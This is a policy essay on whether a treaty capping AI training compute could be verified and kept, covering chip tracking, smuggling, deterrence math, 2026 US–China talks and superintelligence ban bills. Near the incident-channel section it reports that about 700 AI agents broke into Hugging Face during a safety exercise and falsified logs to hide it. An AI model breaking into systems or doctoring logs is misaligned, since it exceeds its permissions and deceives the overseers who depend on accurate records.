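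This calculation assumes that inspectors can tell a real chip from a fake. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, and alleged that the scheme included staging dummy equipment for an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to test whether machines work and to confirm the identity of the people who show them round. Video inspections cost less but are easier to fake. Another option is to ask a buyer at short notice to send back a few randomly chosen chips, though nobody yet does this for export limits.

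Inspections and registries cover only the sites that a government declares. A rival can search for others by satellite without permission. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for the building. In one test, software that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

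Electricity records provide separate evidence, because a data centre draws steady power day and night. But so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories, and inspectors would need the local utility's help to see the records. The largest sites are hard to disguise, since hundreds of thousands of chips use about as much power as a small city. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter, because smelters have comparable power lines and a government could secretly convert one into a data centre.

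A state that tried hard to hide its chips could evade detection better than these figures suggest. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. A run that needs 29,000 chips falls within the range. Other countries would have a good chance of noticing a site that size today, but they couldn't be certain of noticing it.

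### Checking what the chips computed

A developer could train a forbidden model in a data centre that everyone knows about. Each chip would be in its declared place, so inspectors would also need to know what the chips had been doing. One approach, similar to financial accounting, is to compare the computation a data centre could have performed with the computation in its records. A data centre with 50,000 chips can perform about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. If its records account for only 0.7 × 10^26, the remaining 10^26 is enough for a training run at the treaty's limit. Inspectors could use power meters to estimate how much computation the chips had done. They could also test the records by rerunning randomly chosen pieces of the declared work on computers that both sides trusted and comparing the results.

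*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three technical ways to check compliance: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure power use. It adds three that depend on people, which are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each could in principle verify compliance on its own once fully developed, so a violator would have to defeat all six to avoid detection.

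The technical methods for checking limits on computing power are not ready to verify a treaty. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until researchers make substantial progress. Some chips already have relevant security features, which their makers added to protect customers' data, but governments relying on those features would have to trust the company that built the chips. Nobody has yet shown that metering power use and rerunning calculations would expose a developer who disguised a training run as other work. Inspectors must also be able to check compliance without learning enough to copy the model, or developers will have good reason to keep them out.

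Checking a compute cap is still easier than the task Jack Clark described to Congress, a month-long search of a Chinese model for hidden behaviour. Inspectors enforcing a cap need to know how much computing went into a model, but they don't need to predict how it will behave. Even an enforceable cap might not make anyone safer, and Baker and colleagues warn that it remains difficult to work out which technical rules would achieve a policy's purpose.

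Governments could set up whistleblower programmes soonest because they need no new technology. The US Senate has passed a bill that would give people who report chip smuggling between 10% and 30% of the resulting fines and require a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The House has yet to approve it. A US reward might tempt an employee of a reseller in Singapore, but an engineer on a secret government project in China would take a much greater risk by reporting. Baker and colleagues say the effectiveness of whistleblowing is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Small data centres also employ fewer people who might report a violation.

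### A target that shrinks

All these methods get harder to use as developers learn to do more with fewer chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP this year by using about a sixth of that compute next year. The table applies this estimate to a 100-day run and assumes that each chip and its cooling draw one kilowatt.

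| Time since the limit began | Compute for the same capability | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 29 megawatts |
| One year | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 4,800 | 5 megawatts |
| Two years | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 800 | 0.8 megawatts |
| Three years | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 130 | 0.1 megawatts |

Within a year, the run is smaller than the size at which the satellite test succeeded. After two years, the building that houses it could pass for an ordinary commercial one. If the treaty limit were still 10^26, a developer could by then build 35 such models without coming near the limit in any single run. Treaty drafters recommend revising the threshold regularly. Lowering it sixfold each year would keep these models illegal, but it would also make enforcement harder, because inspectors would have to find ever smaller sites.

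The sixfold rate is an estimate of past progress, and it may change. If the rate were threefold a year, the run would still need 3,200 chips after two years. If it were tenfold, the run would need only 290. Faster chips would reduce the number further. But the table shows only how many chips a developer would need to repeat an old achievement. Building a model well beyond today's best would probably still require a very large data centre.

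Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. President Biden's reporting duty, which used that threshold, would have missed them had it still been in force. Kaplan also said that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high, so a government without access to a developer's records could easily misjudge whether a model exceeded a limit.

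Kaplan's figures weaken the case for thresholds more than the case for controls on chips in general. He still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers need chips to try out ideas before a final training run and to serve the finished model to customers. A government that limited the total number of chips a developer held could slow both kinds of work, even if each training run stayed well below any threshold.

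Proposals have responded to the problem with very different limits. Two of those that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would prohibit training runs above 10^27 FLOP, which would take about 290,000 chips for 100 days. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP, which would take about 290 chips for the same period. It would also monitor training above 10^22 FLOP and clusters larger than about 16 H100 chips. Sixteen chips need 18 days to perform 10^22 FLOP but nearly five years to perform 10^24, so the treaty would leave a wide margin between the training it monitors and the training it prohibits, which would absorb some algorithmic progress. But satellites cannot detect 16 chips, so the treaty would have to rely on purchase records and on moving the chips into monitored data centres.

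### How export limits have fared

People have a strong motive to evade American export limits, which are a form of compute control. Huang conceded to the Senate committee that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). He said Nvidia had complied with the law and that the chips leaked out further along a complicated supply chain, from "our customers' customers' customer".

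Senators asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer that the Justice Department is investigating. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips, but had put it on a no-sale list after getting the impression that it did not want inspectors to see every box. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026), Huang learned of a federal investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in the summer of 2025. Inspections can therefore reveal warning signs, but many months may pass before anyone acts on them.

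Estimates of the scale of chip smuggling are incomplete. Mark Beall put it at about 100,000 chips in a single year. The office of Senator Mike Rounds, who introduced the whistleblower bill, cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit trade, traced restricted Nvidia chips to China through universities and Southeast Asian intermediaries, and examined the ownership of an importer whose chip business was worth $4.6 billion. These accounts may overlap, so their figures can't be added together.

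Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Nvidia called the diversion found by authorities and journalists insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had. But 100,000 smuggled chips would be enough for three simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP. They would also equal about 9% of the 1.12 million chips that Epoch AI attributed to China, although the two figures may cover different years and kinds of chip. Smuggling on that scale matters, but it doesn't show that the limits have failed, because nobody knows how many chips China would have bought without them.

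China has also obtained computing power without smuggling. The Trump administration allowed case-by-case sales of Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind its Blackwell line, on condition that sellers screened out military buyers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes such screening as very difficult inside China, because a buyer there can redirect chips after import or act through a shell company. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Nvidia has since stopped these sales.

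Chinese developers can also use American chips remotely, without the chips entering China. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, described reports that they were using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand this way (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A location check would not detect this, because the chips would be where they are supposed to be. The Commerce Department introduced a rule against this kind of access in November 2026, and to enforce it, officials will need to know who rents the chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing how much computing capacity cloud companies provide to each customer, a method they rate as moderately effective but untried for export limits.

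China's own factories have not closed the hardware gap. In December 2025 Tarun Chhabra estimated that American-designed chips were about four times as capable as Chinese chips and that their output was a hundred times as large. Some of the hardware that Chinese companies sell may not come from Chinese factories. Huawei, China's leading technology firm, allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC in Taiwan, according to the think tank CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Counting those chips as Chinese output would overstate what China can make itself.

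The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in chips. Finke puts the American lead at around seven months. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The leading American companies have stronger models that they have not released, so their real lead may be longer.

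Algorithmic progress helps explain why a large shortage of chips can cause such a short delay. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, it rises nearly threefold in seven months. A developer with about a third of the leader's compute could therefore match the leader's model seven months later, if it had learned the same techniques. The shortage may limit the number of people and AI agents China's models can serve at once more than it limits the quality of its best model. A delay of several months may satisfy Chhabra, but not people who fear superintelligence from any country.

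### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring checks on where exported chips end up. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026. Eastland reports that Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, but the act was not yet law at the start of December 2026.

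The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) explains that the version the committee passed gave the department up to a year to do this and let it choose the mechanism. Regular on-site audits would satisfy the requirement. Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal training, objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections without saying they must be unannounced, so a buyer could prepare for them. If the department chose announced audits alone, the act would add much less than its supporters expect.

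The bill would also help to find diverted chips but would not stop anyone from using them. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause under which chips would not need a kill switch or any mechanism that might hinder their functions. Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before operating.

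The debate over the bill shows why claims of infeasibility need checking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not confirm his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Less than three weeks after that report, Nvidia made its own tracking tool compulsory for foreign neoclouds. The association had a commercial reason to oppose the law, and legislators who took its statement at face value would have been too pessimistic about tracking.

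A shortage of staff and money is a better reason to doubt that limits can be enforced. Avellar and Grunewald say the Bureau of Industry and Security struggles to use even its existing methods because of its small budget and outdated technology. They think the $450 million the administration has requested for the bureau for 2027 would still be too little. They propose that accredited private auditors do much of the checking, but no accreditation system exists yet.

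### Where doubters and optimists go wrong

Markham's fear that al-Qaeda might build dangerous AI in secret looks far-fetched today. Beall's smuggling figures imply a price of about $20,000 per chip, so the 29,000 chips for a 10^26 FLOP run would cost some $580 million, before buildings, electricity or engineers. If progress cuts the number of chips needed sixfold each year, then after two years 800 chips would be enough, at a cost of $16 million. A small group could afford that and, if it had the skill, could train a model as capable as one the leading companies had built two years earlier. The calculation suggests that Markham's fear becomes more plausible each year, but it can't show when it might come true, because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take.

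The same applies to Tom, the imaginary doubter who gave cheating only a 20% chance of discovery. His figure is probably too low for a site with 29,000 chips this year, since satellites, power records or employees could each reveal it, but it may be about right for 800 chips in two years. Pollsters who ask about detection should therefore say how large the hidden site is and when the cheating takes place. Whether the risk of discovery would deter a rival is a separate question.

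Optimists tend to make the opposite mistake and judge a treaty by how well inspectors could enforce it in its first year. They may also think that successful location checks on exported chips prove a treaty could be verified, although treaty inspectors would face a government that may control the building, the staff and the network. Baker and colleagues think the missing tools could be built, but say the research still needs funding, trials and hostile testers who try to defeat the tools.

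The order in which governments act could matter as much as the quality of their monitoring tools. Koopmanschap and Barten note that once every new chip goes straight from the factory into a monitored data centre, inspectors need to search only for chips made before the system began. A chip registry would therefore remain useful even after satellites could no longer find violations. Governments could start registering new chips before they agreed on any limit, and the longer they wait, the more untracked chips inspectors would later have to find.

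## Whether the United States and China would agree and comply

Whether inspections deter cheating depends on both the chance of getting caught and how much a government expects to gain. Inspectors who found half of all violations would deter a government that expected little from a secret training run, but not one that expected the run to make it the dominant world power for decades.

### How good the checks would have to be

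Suppose a state has signed a limit on AI and is deciding whether to break it. Count the value of keeping the limit as zero. If the state cheats and nobody notices, it gains g. If others detect the cheating, it loses L. When the chance of detection is p, cheating is worth (1 − p)g − pL on average. The state does better to comply when that figure is negative, which means that

p > g / (g + L)

If g is 20 and L is 80, the chance of detection must exceed 20%. If g rises to 400 and L stays at 80, it must exceed 83%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a bigger gain can make the same inspections and penalty inadequate. Tom, the imaginary doubter who put detection at 20%, would need inspections that are slightly more likely to detect cheating in the first case and more than four times as likely in the second.

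The formula assumes that every detected violation brings the full penalty. Marta and Tom both put the chance of punishment at 85%. If a cheat who escapes punishment keeps the gain, the required chance of detection rises from 20% to 24% in the first case and from 83% to 98% in the second. The penalty could also be small, since the loss of reputation on which Finke relies matters most if countries with and without advanced AI still gain from trading with each other. If punishment were certain but the penalty were 20 instead of 80, the required chances of detection would be 50% and 95%. Almost no inspection system could deter a state that expected to win before anyone could respond, because it would expect a penalty near zero.

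Representative Ritchie Torres's comparison with the atomic bomb implies a very large g. So does President Trump's September 2026 remark, quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, that "Whoever wins super intelligence wins." He added that there would probably be no second place. People who believe this are being consistent, not obstructive, when they demand near-perfect checks. They should also expect a treaty to fail today, since a state might be able to hide 10,000 chips or more.

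People such as Des Browne and Mark Beall, who think the builder could lose control of a superintelligence, should assign g a much lower value. Suppose a secretly built superintelligence is worth 400 to a state that controls it, but means a loss of 1,000 for the state if it escapes control. With L still at 80, how much detection is needed depends on how likely an escape is.

| Chance of losing control | Average gain from undetected cheating | Detection needed |
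|---|---|---|
| 0% | 400 | 83% |
| 10% | 260 | 76% |
| 20% | 120 | 60% |
| 25% | 50 | 38% |
| 30% | −20 | None |

At about 29% the gain disappears, and a government that put the risk any higher would keep the limit even without inspections, as long as it believed its rival was keeping the limit too. If the rival is secretly building a superintelligence anyway, restraint no longer protects anyone from an escape, and the government may prefer to build one first. Even two governments that put the risk this high would therefore want inspections, to reassure each other.

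The condition concerns compliance, which is a separate decision from signing. When deciding whether to sign, a government compares the treaty with continuing the AI race. A government that believes it is winning might refuse even a treaty that nobody could break.

### The September summit

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. They had a small precedent from November 2024, when President Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time China had said so, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

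At their 2026 summit, the United States and China made two written commitments on AI. They set up a dialogue to exchange views on its risks and benefits, with another round due by November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical. The commitments are seventh in a list of eight outcomes from the state news agency Xinhua, reprinted in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

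The American text uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the Chinese text uses "AI". Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and has ordered federal agencies to use his own term for the whole technology. When he praises superintelligence, he is therefore praising AI in general, which doesn't show that he has weighed the particular danger Browne and Beall describe.

Neither commitment limits what anyone may build. Fakti.bg's *US, China set up AI incident hotline* (2026) notes that the published information doesn't specify the channel's format, the institutions involved or the procedure for responding to an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to make its own major AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.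 Until they do both, neither government could prove that the other had broken the promise.

During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shut down a hospital. A government could want to be warned of such an attack even by a rival it didn't trust at all.

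The two leaders' public statements on AI differed. At the White House, Xi called for AI development to remain "always under human control". Trump had posted the same day that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and claimed that China did too. The Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026) cites an American official who thought Xi's words reflected growing concern in China about whether either government could contain AI. If the official is right, Thomas Mahnken's suspicion in 2025 that China was having no such debate is out of date.

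After the summit, Trump told reporters that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was at least a year ahead, and perhaps two. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, as reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Better inspections would not answer this objection to signing, but it would weaken if Trump came to believe Finke's estimate that the lead is about seven months.

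Xi's call for human control also fits two different motives. He may fear losing control of AI, or he may want the United States to slow down because China is behind. Tarun Chhabra would expect the second motive. Opening Chinese data centres to foreign inspectors would be better evidence that Xi fears losing control, because China would be giving something up even while it was behind.

### What came out of Shenzhen

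On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised expectations for the next meeting. He said the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, though he warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese access to American chips in foreign data centres. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

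Bessent, Trump and China's Xinhua news agency then each described what Trump and Xi had agreed on AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions and that "no major military operation" should start without a person. Trump told the press on 20 November that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", because the technology "may be too super". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing Xinhua, reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

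Only the Chinese version rests on an official record of the talks, and it is the vaguest of the three. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* did not find the military agreement in any written statement. The Czech news site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's foreign ministry mentioned no limits on military systems, and asks what human involvement would mean. It could mean that an officer approves a whole operation, or that an officer has to confirm every strike. Bessent's rule covers many more decisions than the 2024 nuclear understanding, which was clearer because everyone knows what using a nuclear weapon means.

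Trump's guardrails are vaguer still. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their content, timing or application. But announcing them was a change for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China and had ruled out "brakes" in September. It gives people who thought Trump would never consider a joint limit with Beijing some reason to reconsider, although he might never negotiate the guardrails.

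The day before that announcement, Trump had told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026). The two statements are consistent if he objects to international bodies but is willing to bargain with Xi directly. In 2025 Xi proposed an international body to set rules, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which Chinese officials said could have its headquarters in Shanghai (Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*). *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported that Washington planned to press the G20 countries not to create any new AI oversight body. So the two governments could agree that AI needs limits but disagree on where to negotiate them. The American position is also an obstacle for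 Andy Burnham, who hopes that the G20 will adopt common principles in 2027.

### Promises by companies and by other governments

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a committee of the board. They would also meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor or testing method.

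No other state is a party to the accord, so it is not an international AI agreement. It could still help with one if its audits got American officials used to checking frontier developers. It does less for the incident channel than it could, because none of its four layers requires reporting incidents to the government, which Triolo thinks is the first thing the channel needs.

Also in November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The same month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global agreement on AI oversight within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026), and governments in Geneva agreed to start work on international rules for autonomous weapons after 13 years of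 discussion (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026).

| 2026 | In writing | Only spoken, or undecided |
|---|---|---|
| US–China summit, 23–25 September | A dialogue and an incident channel | Xi: keep AI under human control. Trump: no brakes |
| White House Accord, 29 September | Voluntary controls and audits at six companies | Whether they will become law |
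| Paris Call, 9 November | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | Deadlines and common risk limits |
| Shenzhen talks, 19 November | China's account: keep AI under human control | Trump: joint guardrails. Bessent: a person in every major military operation |
| Geneva decision, 21 November | Two years for experts to draft rules on autonomous weapons | Whether the rules will bind anyone |
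| UN appeal, 23 November | No commitment by states | Guterres: a global framework within a year, with independent oversight |

Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call, so it is weak evidence about whether they would accept a limit. The Geneva process does include great powers, but they have resisted binding rules there. The United States proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also opposed a binding one. Nothing in the table limits training runs or provides for foreign inspections. The table is therefore relevant to the first of the four feasibility questions, whether states would sign, but provides very little evidence about whether they would comply.

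### Bills to ban superintelligence

Some legislators want the United States to stop advanced AI development without waiting for a treaty. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved.

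The bill would make it American policy to pursue international agreements and use tools such as export controls to prevent superintelligence from being built anywhere, according to the sponsors' press release, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The American pause would begin at once, regardless of what China did. That makes sense to sponsors who expect superintelligence to harm whoever builds it, but looks like surrender to a colleague who expects it to make its builder dominant. Support for the bill is therefore evidence that someone wants to stop development, but a supporter may have no opinion on whether China would stop too.

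The day before, at the United Nations, Trump said of AI, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He was speaking of AI in general, but a president who won't slow it is unlikely to sign a pause on the most advanced kind.

In September the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. On 3 November the Democrats won both chambers, and Casar had said the bill should be one of their first priorities if they did. The election improved its chances of a hearing much more than its chances of becoming law, because Trump could veto it. The bill also lapses when the present Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

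The British equivalent is the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September. It defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to displace, circumvent or neutralise the human authorities responsible. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that the bill would also restrict "precursors", or resources that could contribute to building such a system, and commit Britain to seeking an international ban. Inspectors could check for precursors far more easily than they could determine whether a system met the definition, because counting chips doesn't measure a system's ability to circumvent the authorities.

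More than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham asking him to support the bill, but the government replied that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Bills from individual members seldom become law without the government's help, and this one was unlikely to get much further than its second reading, scheduled for 13 November, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. The letter shows that many British legislators want a ban, though some may have signed to put pressure on ministers, without expecting the United States or China to join.

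### How rivals have kept earlier agreements

The overall rate of compliance with past treaties would be a poor guide to whether countries would comply with an AI treaty, because it mixes promises that were easy to keep with ones that were hard. Most members of the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, never wanted biological weapons, so they give up nothing by staying in it. Treaties between rivals who had something to gain by cheating are a better guide.

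The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 without any inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a large secret weapons programme, which the Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The United States faced the same tiny risk of discovery (p), but it had much less to gain from cheating (g). It had already renounced its biological weapons in 1969, when it judged that they added little to its nuclear arsenal.

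The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 did provide for inspections. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it. The inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty. The sequence fits the deterrence condition, but relations between the two countries had got much worse by then, so the end of inspections may not be why the treaty broke down.

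States can also leave a treaty lawfully instead of breaking it. Finke examined nuclear, biological and environmental agreements and found that none set out conditions under which the treaty would have achieved its purpose and could end. They mostly regulate how a state can withdraw. Whether a state has left a treaty or violated it can be disputed. The United Nations, for example, doesn't recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate. Anyone counting violations would have to decide how to classify such a case.

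Finke recommends that an AI treaty require four months' notice of withdrawal, which would be short by past standards. Roughly seven in ten of the 86 international agreements studied by the political scientists Koremenos and Nau had a longer notice period. A short period reduces the gain from cheating, because a government that changed its mind could soon leave and race openly. But it also gives the other parties less time to catch up with a government that prepared in secret before giving notice.

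The most recent evidence on compliance comes from the trade truce that the United States and China reached in October 2025, in which China promised to ease supplies of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. Washington says China has not kept this promise, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). China has extended its suspension of some export restrictions until January, and it accuses the United States of double standards over trade controls. The dispute gives some support to people who expect China to keep agreements selectively. But China loses leverage over the United States by sharing rare earths, whereas its leaders would have their own reason to keep to a limit on an AI they feared.

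Beijing also has reason to doubt that the United States would comply, even if Chinese officials believe Trump is sincere. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI within days of taking office, and the next president could drop Trump's guardrails as quickly. Guo Shan, an economist at the consultancy Hutong Research, said in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that Trump had less room to deliver on his promises after the midterm elections.

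### What specialists predicted

Specialists' short-term forecasts were fairly accurate in 2026. Before the September summit, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that he had "tepid expectations" and that the most likely result was a hotline, which is roughly what happened. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution expected no major breakthrough in November, but thought that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones.

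Chris McGuire, a former official at the National Security Council, thought the September results might be close to the most the two countries could agree to, because China was close enough behind the United States to believe it could catch up. Substantive joint guardrails would show that he was too pessimistic. Specialists at Fudan University in Shanghai were more hopeful about the long term, calling the prospects for cooperation on AI "promising" in an assessment of Trump's visit to Beijing in May (Fudan University, 2026).

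These forecasts are in words rather than numbers and mostly concern the next meeting, so they can't be turned into a probability that the two countries will sign a binding limit. The Council on Foreign Relations' experts thought a deal between Washington and Beijing was the most likely route. The events of autumn 2026 have made such a deal a little easier to imagine, since the two governments now have a forum for discussing one. They have not yet used it to discuss inspections or a cap on training.

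### Where public pessimism fits

About a third of Americans told GovAI in 2018 that the United States and China were unlikely to cooperate on safe AI. If an exchange of views counts as cooperation, events have since proved them wrong. Slightly more respondents doubted that the two countries would cooperate on AI cyberattacks, and the incident channel may bring some cooperation there too. Respondents who took cooperation to mean common rules have no reason to change their answer, and neither do those who doubted that the two countries would ban autonomous weapons.

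The 74% of voters who had no trust in the Chinese Communist Party to keep an AI agreement have not yet been proved right or wrong, because China has had no limit to comply with. They may also have doubted the wrong government. During 2026 the American president publicly refused to slow down, while the Chinese president called for human control, though he gave up nothing by doing so. Baroness Neville-Jones had foreseen American resistance in January.

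Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. A text setting out the guardrails would be further evidence that the two countries are willing to sign an agreement. Evidence about compliance may come first from the incident channel. For example, if a Chinese company's AI agents broke into an American hospital's computers and Beijing reported it before Washington found out, China would have kept its promise even though the report was embarrassing and it could have stayed silent without being noticed.

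## Whether information and argument change minds

Campaigners and researchers have tried to change people's views on limiting AI, using news articles, opinion polls, a lecture, emails and private briefings. They have usually measured whether people wanted limits, feared AI or asked to learn more. Only one small pilot study had people read something and then estimate how likely the United States and China were to accept inspections or a pause.

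### News articles about an arms race

GovAI's 2018 survey included an experiment that randomly assigned what respondents read. About a quarter read only a statement that an AI arms race was beginning, and the others also read one of three short news articles. One article quoted a senior National Security Council official and argued for heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The other two warned that the race could make a catastrophic war more likely, one quoting Elon Musk and the other quoting Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

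Everyone then said whether they supported investing in military AI and whether they supported cooperating with China. GovAI found that the articles had little effect, except that the one quoting Musk reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. GovAI reported no comparable rise in support for cooperation.

The exception could be due to chance, because three articles and two questions make six comparisons. Even if none of the articles had any effect, at least one comparison would pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance about 26% of the time. The Hawking article also warned of war but had little effect, so the warning alone can't explain the result.

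GovAI asked the same respondents how likely cooperation with China was, but did not report whether the articles changed their answers. If respondents answered that question after reading the articles, the data could still show whether the articles affected beliefs about feasibility.

The survey also found that respondents misperceived how American and Chinese AI research compare. 46% rated American research as above average or the best in the world, while 52% said this of China's. GovAI suggested testing whether accurate information about the two countries would change opinions. Such information might change beliefs about whether the two countries would sign an agreement, since people who think China is ahead may expect it to refuse.

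### Reminding voters about China

In the May 2024 poll, America's New Majority Project asked the same voters twice whether they preferred fast AI development or limits on it. Between the two, it asked the questions about Chinese leadership in AI and trust in the Chinese Communist Party. Support for limits fell from 66% to 50%, and support for fast development rose from 19% to 33%. The rise varied greatly by generation.

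| Generation | Fast development, first answer | Fast development, second answer | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby boomers and older | 14% | 30% | +16 |
| Generation X | 16% | 36% | +20 |
| Millennials | 25% | 33% | +8 |
| Generation Z | 34% | 35% | +1 |
| All voters | 19% | 33% | +14 |

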